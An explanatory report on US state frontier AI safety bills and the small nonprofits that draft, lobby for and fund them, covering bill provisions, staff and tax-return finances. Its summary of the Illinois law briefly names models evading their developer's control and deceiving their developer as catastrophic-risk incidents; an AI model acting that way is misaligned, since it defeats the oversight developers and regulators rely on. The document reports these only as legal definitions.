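# Advocacy groups behind state frontier AI safety bills in the United States

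## What is a state frontier AI bill, and what does it mean to sponsor one?

A state frontier AI bill is a proposed state law that puts duties on companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, and legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee have introduced similar bills. A few small nonprofits, chiefly Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, have helped write many of these bills and lobbied for them.

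Frontier bills make up a small part of state AI legislation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Other state AI laws tend to concern what people do with the technology, such as faked images, chatbots that talk to children, and software used to discipline employees. A frontier bill concerns the model itself and how its developer tests it, protects it from theft, and responds when something goes wrong.

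### What the bills require

The three enacted laws all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the threshold applies to the total over all of training. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to reach it. A lawyers' briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

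It is harder to say how many models are above the threshold now. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of the state bills from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists only three as of May 2026, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. That count is probably too low, because developers seldom publish how much computation they use, and New York expects Anthropic, which has no model among the three, to register under its law as well, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

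Legislators use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its danger because the developer knows that amount before anyone has tested the model. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), critics of California's first frontier bill argued that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models trained by more efficient methods. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill in 2024.

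The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duty is to publish a safety framework, the developer's own plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the Illinois law, the framework must also cover cybersecurity and the response to accidents, and the developer must follow it and update it every year. The bills require plans that leading companies were already publishing voluntarily, under names such as "responsible scaling policy". Phillips-Robins and Singer found in 2025 that these practices varied between companies and that no law required them.

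These bills define catastrophic risk narrowly. Illinois sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, and its definition also includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and models that evade their developer's control. The term does not cover bias, fraud or lost jobs.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. In Illinois, these include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The deadline for a report is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. For Illinois, CSIS gives a usual limit of 15 days, but the Mondaq briefing, which quotes the act, gives 72 hours, or 24 when someone's life is in imminent danger.

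The sources also disagree about whistleblower protection, which bars companies from punishing employees who report safety concerns. According to the Mondaq briefing, all three laws include it. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included it but legislators later removed it, and Phillips-Robins and Singer likewise found none in the text the legislature passed. The better evidence therefore suggests that only California and Illinois have it.

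State officials enforce the laws through civil penalties, which in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue over the safety duties. Only Illinois requires third-party audits. Starting in January 2028, an independent auditor must check each large frontier developer every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

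Most of this is mandatory disclosure. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would also have created new liability for developers and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Later bills have left out both provisions.

### Why states act

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for their failure to do so (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative behind Utah's bill, likewise told a Washington panel on December 1, 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. None of the three speakers, who included the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate, predicted a comprehensive federal law within the next year (Keith,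 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Federal law could still override state AI laws. This is called preemption, and it can take several forms. A moratorium would bar states from enforcing AI laws for a number of years; the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year one from a budget bill. Floor preemption is much milder, since Congress would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, to use floor preemption, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. President Trump has meanwhile ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But that order is not a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy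 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and neither are the administration's other moves against state AI laws.

State laws on AI models also affect developers outside the state. According to the Mondaq briefing, the three laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. This makes state capitols attractive to small organizations, because a bill that gets a willing legislator, a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature can bind the whole industry. Technology companies object to this reach. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, warned the Washington panel that differing state requirements make things harder for firms that operate nationwide and cost smaller businesses the most. So far, the frontier laws have been similar enough that the Mondaq briefing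 advises companies to meet all three with a single compliance program.

### What a sponsor is

In these states, an outside group needs a legislator to introduce its bill. In California, that legislator is called the bill's author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organization that formally backs the bill and often proposed it. For example, the state's federation of labor unions sponsored SB 947, a 2026 law on automated decisions about workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

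In other states, the sponsor is a legislator. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists a "Chief Sponsor" and a "Senate Sponsor", both of them lawmakers. Nebraska calls this legislator the "introducer". A group can therefore be a sponsor in California and have no official title in New York, although its staff may have done much the same work in both states.

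### How an outside group moves a bill

A sponsoring group first finds a legislator, preferably one who sits on the right committee or is already interested in technology. The group then supplies draft text, which the legislature's lawyers put into statutory form. States also reuse each other's text. California's law was a model for the Illinois act. The Utah and Nebraska bills of 2026 both require a "public safety and child protection plan", and Tennessee's bill is titled the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Such similar phrasing suggests a common source, though it does not show who drafted it.

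People the group pays to lobby must generally register with the state and disclose their spending, which makes it possible to compare the groups' spending with the technology industry's. The group's staff, whether or not they are registered, also testify when a committee takes up the bill. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project as testifying in favor at the February 2026 hearing, along with the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, and lists no one testifying against the bill.

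Recruiting those witnesses is part of the work, because a specialist group with few members in the state needs local allies to show legislators that their constituents care. Coalition letters and polls serve the same purpose. Fiefia launched his bill with the claim that 90% of Utah voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from the bill's own side, and answers to such polls depend heavily on how the pollster describes the bill. Opponents use many of the same tools. CCIA testified against a broad Connecticut AI bill in March 2026 and wrote to the governor in May asking for a veto, but he signed it.

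The last task, and often the longest, is negotiating amendments with legislators, companies and the governor's office. The group has to decide which provisions it can give up. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In Nebraska, the committee voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill, but with an amendment that replaced its entire text with a different senator's bill on chatbots.

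Federal tax and election law limit which organizations can do which parts of this work:

- A 501(c)(3) is a charity, named after a section of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts; it may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates.
- A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby without limit, but its donors get no such deduction.
- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates.

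Advocacy organizations often run both a charity and a 501(c)(4), and "Action" or "Action Fund" in a name usually indicates the lobbying arm.

### The main bills

According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, SB 1047 was the first state or national bill to specifically address extreme risks from frontier models. Seven other bills have mattered most since then.

| Bill and lead legislators | State | Year | Outcome as of December 2026 |
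|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Scott Wiener | California | 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, Scott Wiener | California | 2025 | Newsom signed it in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | New York | 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; audits start in January 2028 |
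| HB 4668, Sarah Lightner | Michigan | 2025 | Not enacted |
| HB 286, Doug Fiefia | Utah | 2026 | Failed; the House never held a final vote |
| LB 1083, Tanya Storer | Nebraska | 2026 | Failed; the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17, 2026 |
| HB 1898 and SB 2171, Jason Zachary and Ken Yager | Tennessee | 2026 | Failed; the House passed it 94 to 0, the Senate did not |

In late October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, listed the same three states as having enacted such laws. In CSIS's judgment, Michigan's bill was "not close to final approval" in June. It will lapse if it has not passed when the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of December.

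Support in committee or in one chamber has been a poor predictor of a bill's outcome. In Utah, a House committee recommended Fiefia's bill 8–0, as the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recorded in January. The White House then circulated a memo calling the bill "unfixable", and the Utah House set it aside days later, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Fiefia says he will bring it back in the coming session. In Tennessee, the Senate sent its version back to committee on April 15, the day before the House passed the bill with no votes against, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows.

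## Which groups are behind the bills, and who works for them?

California's two frontier AI bills have official outside sponsors. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 in 2025 with the Secure AI Project. None of the four has a large staff. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project work only on AI, and several people have worked for more than one of them or for closely related groups. Economic Security California Action campaigns against poverty and monopoly, and took up AI as part of that work.

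| Group | Founded | Legal form | Leaders | Staff | Frontier bills sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | July 2020 | A 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) | Sneha Revanur, president; Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, co-executive directors | 10 in August 2026 | SB 1047, SB 53 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | July 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Varun Krovi, executive director; Dan Hendrycks, president in 2024 | 4 employees during 2024; one name on its team page in February 2026 | SB 1047 |
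| Secure AI Project | By February 2025 | Nonprofit | Nick Beckstead, chief executive | At least 4 | SB 53 |
| Economic Security California Action | National parent dates from 2016 | Lobbying arm of the parent's California branch | Teri Olle, vice president | 6 on the California team in late 2025 | SB 1047, SB 53 |

### Encode

Sneha Revanur was a 15-year-old high school student when she started Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020. Its members were unpaid students. Their first campaign opposed Proposition 25, a measure on California's November 2020 ballot that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic scores of how risky a defendant was to release. Voters rejected the measure. By 2024 the network claimed a thousand young members on every inhabited continent, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander supported SB 1047 and drew his account of that fight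 largely from anonymous allies.

Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Revanur in May, writes that Encode found it difficult to turn the energy of its thousand student volunteers into influence over laws. The group stopped trying to interest young people in AI policy one at a time and sought allies who already had something to lose. The allies Revanur lists include family-first conservatives, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who want to stop software from cloning their voices.

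This might work better because a parents' group or an actors' union has its own members, standing with legislators and a grievance that needs no technical explanation. Such groups usually lack someone who follows AI bills full time and knows which other groups would sign the same letter. A small paid staff can do that job more easily than a large body of part-time students. Revanur also argues that the groups would not all have found one another without active coordination.

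The change was already under way during the fight over SB 1047, when Encode recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI. He worried that a movement with such allies would become a general campaign against the technology. Revanur replies that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will not trade for support.

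The enacted laws bear her out so far. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk and leave voice cloning and companion chatbots to other bills. But Encode's small staff also spends time on some of its allies' causes separately. Encode lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes, among its achievements, and one of its directors has worked on protecting children from AI companions. This may be how the coalition holds together, since each member can expect help with its own bill without having it written into the frontier bill.

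Encode has since dropped "Justice" from its name. In August 2026 its site listed ten people, with seven in Washington, Revanur in San Francisco, Seve Christian in Sacramento and Jesse Rothman in Boston. Revanur, who studied at Stanford, is president, and Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors in Washington. Encode is best known for state laws, but most of its people are in Washington partly because both directors, according to their biographies, have spent much of their time on work in Congress. They have defended state laws against preemption and secured a provision that keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands.

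According to the biographies that Encode publishes, state work falls mainly to three people:

- Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, is also vice president of state affairs and leads state policy.
- Christian, the director of California policy, spent seven years on the staff of the state legislature.
- Rothman manages coalitions for both state and federal bills, and earlier directed a task force on AI at the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank.

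Brian McGrail, Encode's senior policy counsel, was an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. Claire Larkin was previously chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. None of the ten biographies mentions a career in AI research. Revanur says advocacy requires both persuading people and questioning every claim the way AI safety researchers do, and that each habit tends to weaken the other. Judging by the biographies, Encode has hired mostly for persuasion.

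Encode has both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). In a job advertisement, *Head of Operations / COO*, it sought a manager to divide costs and work between the two, maintain its lobbying registrations and perhaps set up more entities. The advertisement lists the New York law among Encode's achievements, but not the Illinois one. Encode, which had no paid staff six years earlier, had seven employees at the time and expected to have as many as 20 within eighteen months. The job paid $170,000 to $200,000, or more for an exceptional candidate.

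### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

In July 2023, the leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) formed the Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) for advocacy and lobbying. CAIS, a research and advocacy organization in San Francisco led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, is a 501(c)(3) (Center for AI Safety, 2025).

The first tax return, for 2023, lists two employees, as reproduced in Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*. Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, worked full time as director. Hendrycks, the president, worked five hours a week and Bri Treece, the secretary, worked fifteen, both without pay.

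The Action Fund had four employees by 2024, according to its next return, which Siviq reproduces. One was Calvin, then its senior policy counsel. That year it spent about three times as much on outside lawyers, lobbyists and other contractors as on its own staff, so its part in SB 1047 depended heavily on hired firms. Calvin was its main link to the people carrying the bill. He led the collaboration with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and with Encode, according to an earlier version of Encode's biography of him, *Nathan Calvin*.

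Press and blog accounts often name the Center for AI Safety as the sponsor of SB 1047. The tax return names the Action Fund as the co-sponsor, which is more reliable because the distinction matters for tax purposes. The center calls the Action Fund its "sister organization in DC" in a job advertisement for a chief of staff, and Hendrycks headed both in 2024. Yet the Action Fund answered "no" on its 2024 return when asked whether it was related to any other organization. These facts need not contradict each other, because the tax authorities' test depends mostly on control, for example whether one body chooses most of the other's board, and a shared president does not meet it.

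Hendrycks drew more personal criticism than the leader of any other sponsor. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave away about $20 million in equity in an AI company after opponents of SB 1047 called the stake a conflict of interest. He was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, one of the few developers to support the bill.

The Action Fund has since moved away from state bills. In 2024 it described its purpose as promoting policies "at the US federal and state levels", and its job advertisement that year, *Policy Generalist*, was for someone who would spend the first six months on California policy and about one week a month in the state. By May 2025 it was asking for a registry of advanced AI chips and for hardware that would disable chips in unauthorized countries, both matters for the federal government. It still wanted whistleblower protection, which SB 53 later provided,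 but it did not sponsor that bill.

In July 2026 the CAIS Action Fund listed its priorities as American chip manufacturing, security for computing hardware, preventing malicious use, and international cooperation, with no state bill among them. In February 2026 its *Action Fund Team* page named only Krovi. The page may leave out junior staff or contractors, but it hardly suggests a multistate campaign. The center is also moving toward national issues. When it announced in June 2026 that Devin Kim, formerly of xAI, would be its new president, Hendrycks said, "Frontier AI is now a national security technology," according to BriefGlance's *AI Safety's Power Play*. The center's advertisement lists six areas of work, including one called "Federal" and none for the states.

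### The Secure AI Project

As the Action Fund withdrew from state legislation, Nick Beckstead, a former colleague of its founders, was building the Secure AI Project to work almost entirely on such legislation. Beckstead had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. On his personal page, *About Me* (2025), last updated on February 18 of that year, he writes that he "recently founded" the group. He most likely did so in the months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and in any case before SB 53 became a frontier bill.

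Beckstead previously worked at institutions associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. After earning a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2014 he became an early employee of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where he managed grants for science and AI safety research. He then ran the Future Fund, a grantmaker that the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. He knows the movement's donors and researchers far better than a typical lobbyist would, which helps an organization get started but also makes it easy for opponents to label it an effective altruist group.

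Thomas Woodside founded the Secure AI Project with him. Woodside also had ties to the Center for AI Safety through *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. Scott Wisor is the project's policy director. Andrew Doris, who testified for Nebraska's bill in February 2026, has also worked there.

The Secure AI Project has the narrowest remit of the four sponsors. According to its entry on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, it works on state laws that would make the largest developers more open about how they guard against severe risks. It does not campaign on deepfakes or chip exports, and it has no student network or celebrity supporters. Its staff can therefore follow one kind of bill from state to state, including states where no other sponsor has an employee.

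### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action is part of the Economic Security Project, a national organization that Natalie Foster, Dorian Warren and Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes launched in 2016 to promote a guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with no conditions attached. The names of its parts can be confusing. For example, Alexander names the national lobbying arm, Economic Security Project Action, as the sponsor of SB 1047. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action*, an entry in the California newsroom's database of who lobbies the legislature, treats the national and California names as belonging to related organizations.

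Most of Economic Security Project's work has nothing to do with AI. In *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, the group says it helped Stockton's mayor, Michael Tubbs, run the first guaranteed-income trial led by an American mayor. It says its efforts have since grown to 130 trials, more than 30 of them in California, and that it helped triple two state tax credits for low-income families in 2019. The group also fights corporate mergers and restrictive contracts, and runs a network of like-minded organizations called the California Antimonopoly Table.

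The group came to AI through its campaign against monopoly. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Start-ups and university researchers must rent from these companies or go without. The group fears that AI will make the firms that already dominate the technology industry even more dominant. It wants a public alternative, and often cites as a model CalRx, a state program to supply low-cost medicines. CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, would give researchers and small companies free or low-cost access. *Kat Phan*, a profile of one of the group's policy researchers, explains the reasoning: if control of AI infrastructure is as dangerous to competition as any other monopoly, the public should own some of it.

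Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Economic Security Project Action came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and that "apparently" somebody struck a deal to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups in a single bill. Alexander was clearly reporting this secondhand, but it fits the text of SB 1047 and SB 53, which both paired safety duties for large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI with a plan for CalCompute. A bill on catastrophic risk was a useful but not obvious vehicle for CalCompute, since a state could enact either part without the other.

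Teri Olle leads the California work. She began as a lawyer and then campaigned on toxic chemicals, pesticides, hunger and getting more women into politics, according to The Org's *Teri Olle*. In late 2025 the California page listed five other people, including Mónica V. Lazo, who directed campaigns, and Phan, who works from New York. Two of the six had titles that suggest national duties, so probably fewer than six worked mainly on California, and fewer still mainly on AI.

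### How the groups share people and work

Calvin and McGrail both worked at the Action Fund before they joined Encode. Beckstead worked for the affiliated Center for AI Safety, and Woodside wrote with the center's director. Three of the four sponsors therefore draw on the same small professional circle around the center. Christian instead moved from the legislature to a sponsor, after serving as the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring.

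Staff have carried experience from earlier bills to later ones. Calvin had negotiated one frontier bill before he began advising on the next, and Christian knew SB 53 from inside the legislature. When the Action Fund turned to federal policy, people with experience of the first California bill stayed in the field by joining other groups.

The overlap also affects how much weight a legislator should give to the number of groups behind a bill. Three AI safety organizations on a letter may represent a dozen or so people, some of them former colleagues, who share most of their assumptions. Economic Security California Action has no such career ties to the others, at least among its senior staff, so its support is better evidence that a bill appeals beyond the AI safety world. But it also had an interest in the two bills it sponsored, because both included its own proposal.

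Judging by job titles and public appearances, the sponsors divide the work roughly by what each can offer. Encode gathers allies, talks to the press and handles legal disputes. The Secure AI Project has policy specialists who testify on the details of bills. Economic Security California Action has the trust of progressive groups in Sacramento, which worked with it on tax credits long before frontier AI was an issue there. For SB 1047, the Action Fund supplied lawyers and lobbyists. It is harder to tell who drafts what, because sponsors seldom publish their drafts and legislators' staff rewrite them.

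### Groups that support the bills without sponsoring them

Several larger or broader organizations have backed frontier bills without formally sponsoring them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, based in Washington, D.C., is the most similar to the sponsors. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads the group, which focuses mostly on Congress.

The Future of Life Institute is older than any of the AI groups among the sponsors. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it with four others in 2014. It became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, a far more drastic request than any in the state bills. The institute also makes grants, and Encode, one of the sponsors, names it as a donor, so some of its influence on state legislation comes through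 Encode.

Two technology entrepreneurs, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, started the Transparency Coalition in Washington State. It focuses on making companies disclose the data they use to train AI and on chatbots that talk to children. Frontier models are a smaller part of its work, but it follows AI bills in many state legislatures and can comment on them as a group outside the circle around the Center for AI Safety.

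## Who funds the groups?

Gifts and grants pay for nearly all of the sponsors' work, but the public can trace only part of the money. Encode names some of its donors but not how much they gave. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project file tax returns that show their yearly income but not who provided it. The closest available figures for Economic Security California Action are those of Economic Security Project Action, the national organization that launched it.

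| Group | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2024 | Donors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Not on its website | Not on its website | Seven funders, without amounts or years |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $718,870 | $3,577,153 | None in its tax return |
| Secure AI Project | None | $195,025 | None in its tax return |
| Economic Security Project Action (national) | $2,485,007 | $4,599,042 | None in its tax return |

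The figures come from tax returns reproduced by Siviq and ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*. They cover 2024, the year of SB 1047, but not 2025, when California and New York enacted their laws. Such a delay in filing is normal. The Secure AI Project signed its 2024 return on October 30, 2025, and the Action Fund signed its return on November 17.

### How charitable money can pay for lobbying

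A nonprofit's yearly return, Form 990, lists its income, its best-paid contractors and its leaders' salaries. It also includes a schedule of large donors, but charities and 501(c)(4) groups may leave the names out of the public copy. Foundations and other grantmaking charities must list their grants on their own returns, so those returns can show who funded a group even when the group's own return doesn't. Gifts that individuals make directly to a 501(c)(4) don't appear in any such list.

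Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity holds for them. They take the tax deduction when they pay in and later recommend who should receive the money. Records of the gift name the charity that holds the account. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust among the main funders of the Center for AI Safety, the research charity whose leaders formed the Action Fund. Both funders run donor-advised funds, so it is hard to tell from their names whose money it was.

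Many charities choose a test that limits their lobbying to 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in all. The Center for AI Safety had a budget of $7.2 million in 2024, which would allow it about $510,000. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 that year, not counting its own staff. The charity would have used almost its whole allowance if it had paid those firms itself.

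Private foundations pay a penalty tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying, but they may give a public charity general support, and the charity may then lobby within its own limit. A charity may also give money to a 501(c)(4). The grant counts against the charity's limit if the recipient may lobby with it, but not if the charity restricts it to research or public education. Even a restricted grant lets the recipient put more of its other money into lobbying. A foundation's statement that it paid for no lobbying can therefore be true even if its grant made more lobbying possible.

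Sister organizations can also split the cost of the same employees. In 2023 Economic Security Project Action, a lobbying arm, paid 40% of the salary of Teri Olle, who leads its California work, and related organizations paid the rest. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, it paid 60%, or $107,602 of about $179,000, presumably because she spent more of her time on legislation. Its tax return for that year, which Siviq reproduces, lists no employees but reports nearly $1.5 million in pay and benefits and a debt of $754,681 to a related organization. This suggests that the charity employs the staff and the lobbying arm reimburses it for their time.

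The same return shows that money also went the other way, with Economic Security Project Action giving $482,279, almost half of its total grants, to its sister charity, the Economic Security Project. The charity is much larger, with revenue of $14.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*.

### Encode's donors

Encode lists these funders on its website:

- the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund
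- the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, founded
- the Heising-Simons Foundation, a family foundation in California
- the We Are Family Foundation
- America's Promise Alliance
- the Future of Life Institute
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances

Several of these support young people's projects, unsurprisingly for a group that began as a student network. The last two are the most concerned with threats to humanity's survival. A shorter version of the list, apparently for mobile phones, includes only the first three and "others", so it leaves out both.

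The list is incomplete, since Encode introduces the names with "such as" and mentions individual donors without naming them. It also does not separate gifts to Encode's charity from gifts to its lobbying arm, which Congress.wiki identifies as Encode AI Corporation. Because foundations mostly give to charities, the unnamed individuals may matter more to the lobbying arm, which reported $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses in a July 2025 filing (Encode AI, 2025).

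Encode's total budget is probably well over $1 million. It had ten staff in August 2026 and had offered at least $170,000 a year for a head of operations. If the ten earned half that on average, their salaries would total $850,000 a year, before benefits, rent and outside lobbyists.

Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, is not on Encode's list of donors. But Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico in 2023 that his philanthropies were the group's main source of money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The article also cites recent tax filings that show grantmakers linked to Omidyar still giving to Encode, but it gives no amounts. His organizations may be among the donors that Encode does not name, or their money may arrive through a pooled fund. Revanur made her statement before Encode sponsored its first frontier bill,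 so it does not show who paid for that work.

Encode names the Future of Life Institute as a donor, but the money is hard to trace. The institute's *Financial Statements* report that it gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025 but do not list the recipients, so Encode's share is unknown. The institute received $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue from the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board its executive director sits. The accounts do not identify Lightcone's donors.

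Encode says it accepts no money from corporations, foreign governments or "executives at top AI companies". This addresses the suspicion that AI developers fund the group to shape their own regulation, but only for direct gifts. The rule as written does not cover investors in those companies, former executives, or foundations that either might fund. Because donors are named without amounts, it is also impossible to tell whether Encode depends on any one of them.

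### The Action Fund and the Secure AI Project

The Action Fund's income rose fivefold from 2023, when the group existed for less than half the year, to 2024. Nearly all of it was contributions, none of which the group reported as government grants or money from related organizations. The contributions could still include a grant from the Center for AI Safety, because the two groups did not count as related for tax purposes.

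The group spent about $2.4 million in 2024. Apart from lobbyists, its largest costs were $765,098 for other outside services and $476,914 for lawyers. Varun Krovi, the executive director, received $293,975 including benefits. The return does not separate work on SB 1047 from federal work, so the cost of the campaign for the bill is unknown. The group ended the year with almost $1.8 million, enough for about nine more months at the same rate, so a lack of money does not appear to explain its later move from state bills to federal policy.

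Nick Beckstead's Secure AI Project, a 501(c)(4), started 2024 with no assets, received $195,025 in contributions that year and spent nothing, according to Siviq's copy of its tax return. The return lists Beckstead as working 40 hours a week without pay.

A single donor could have given that amount. The group must have raised much more in 2025 and 2026, because it went on to employ at least four people and hire lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. It does not publicly disclose its donors, and outsiders know less about its funding than about that of the other three sponsors.

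### Economic Security Project Action

Economic Security Project Action appears in the table as the richest sponsor, but most of its work is not about AI. Its revenue has fluctuated since 2018 without a clear trend: about $1 million that year, $3.8 million in 2019, $0.9 million in 2020, $4.5 million in 2021 and $2.9 million in 2022. Its revenue in 2024 was only slightly higher than in 2021, when no state was considering a frontier bill. There is no sign in these figures that AI donors transformed its finances.

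The 2024 return describes Economic Security California Action as an affiliate that began that year and led a public campaign for AI legislation, including SB 1047. The return does not list the campaign's cost. The national group paid outside lobbyists $40,000 in 2024, a small fraction of what the Action Fund paid.

Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes chairs the board without pay. As chair, he is an obvious possible donor, but the returns do not show whether he gives or how much. Apart from the large grant to its sister charity, the returns list grants by the group of $7,700 to $90,000 to recipients including the New York Immigration Coalition and several state policy centers.

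### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, is the funder that critics mention most often. Dustin Moskovitz, another co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* lists some of its grants:

- $97 million in two grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, in 2019 and 2021
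- $15.5 million to the think tank RAND in April and May 2023, for research on AI and on biological threats
- nearly $3 million in 2022 for fellows who work on technology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks
- $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety in late 2022

The last grant is a direct link to the sponsors' circle, but the research charity received it several months before the Action Fund existed. The charity also seems to have depended less on one source in later years. Impala reports that no single funder provided half or more of the charity's revenue, which was $10.2 million in 2024.

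The Open Philanthropy Action Fund can lobby for itself. According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, it filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to the Kyle House Group, a lobbying firm. The total is $110,000 if the second report repeats or corrects the first, and $220,000 otherwise. Both reports cover federal rather than state lobbying, and neither gives an area of interest.

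None of these grants or payments went to a sponsor for work on a state bill. But the Secure AI Project and the Action Fund withhold their donors' names, so public records cannot rule out such funding.

### The criticism and the replies

Politico argued in 2023 that one billionaire-backed funder had built a network of seemingly separate experts who pushed Washington toward the same view of AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that lawmakers could adopt the network's policies without noticing the interests behind them. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

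Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that worry about future catastrophes would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that requiring licenses to develop advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Moskovitz had financial links to both companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

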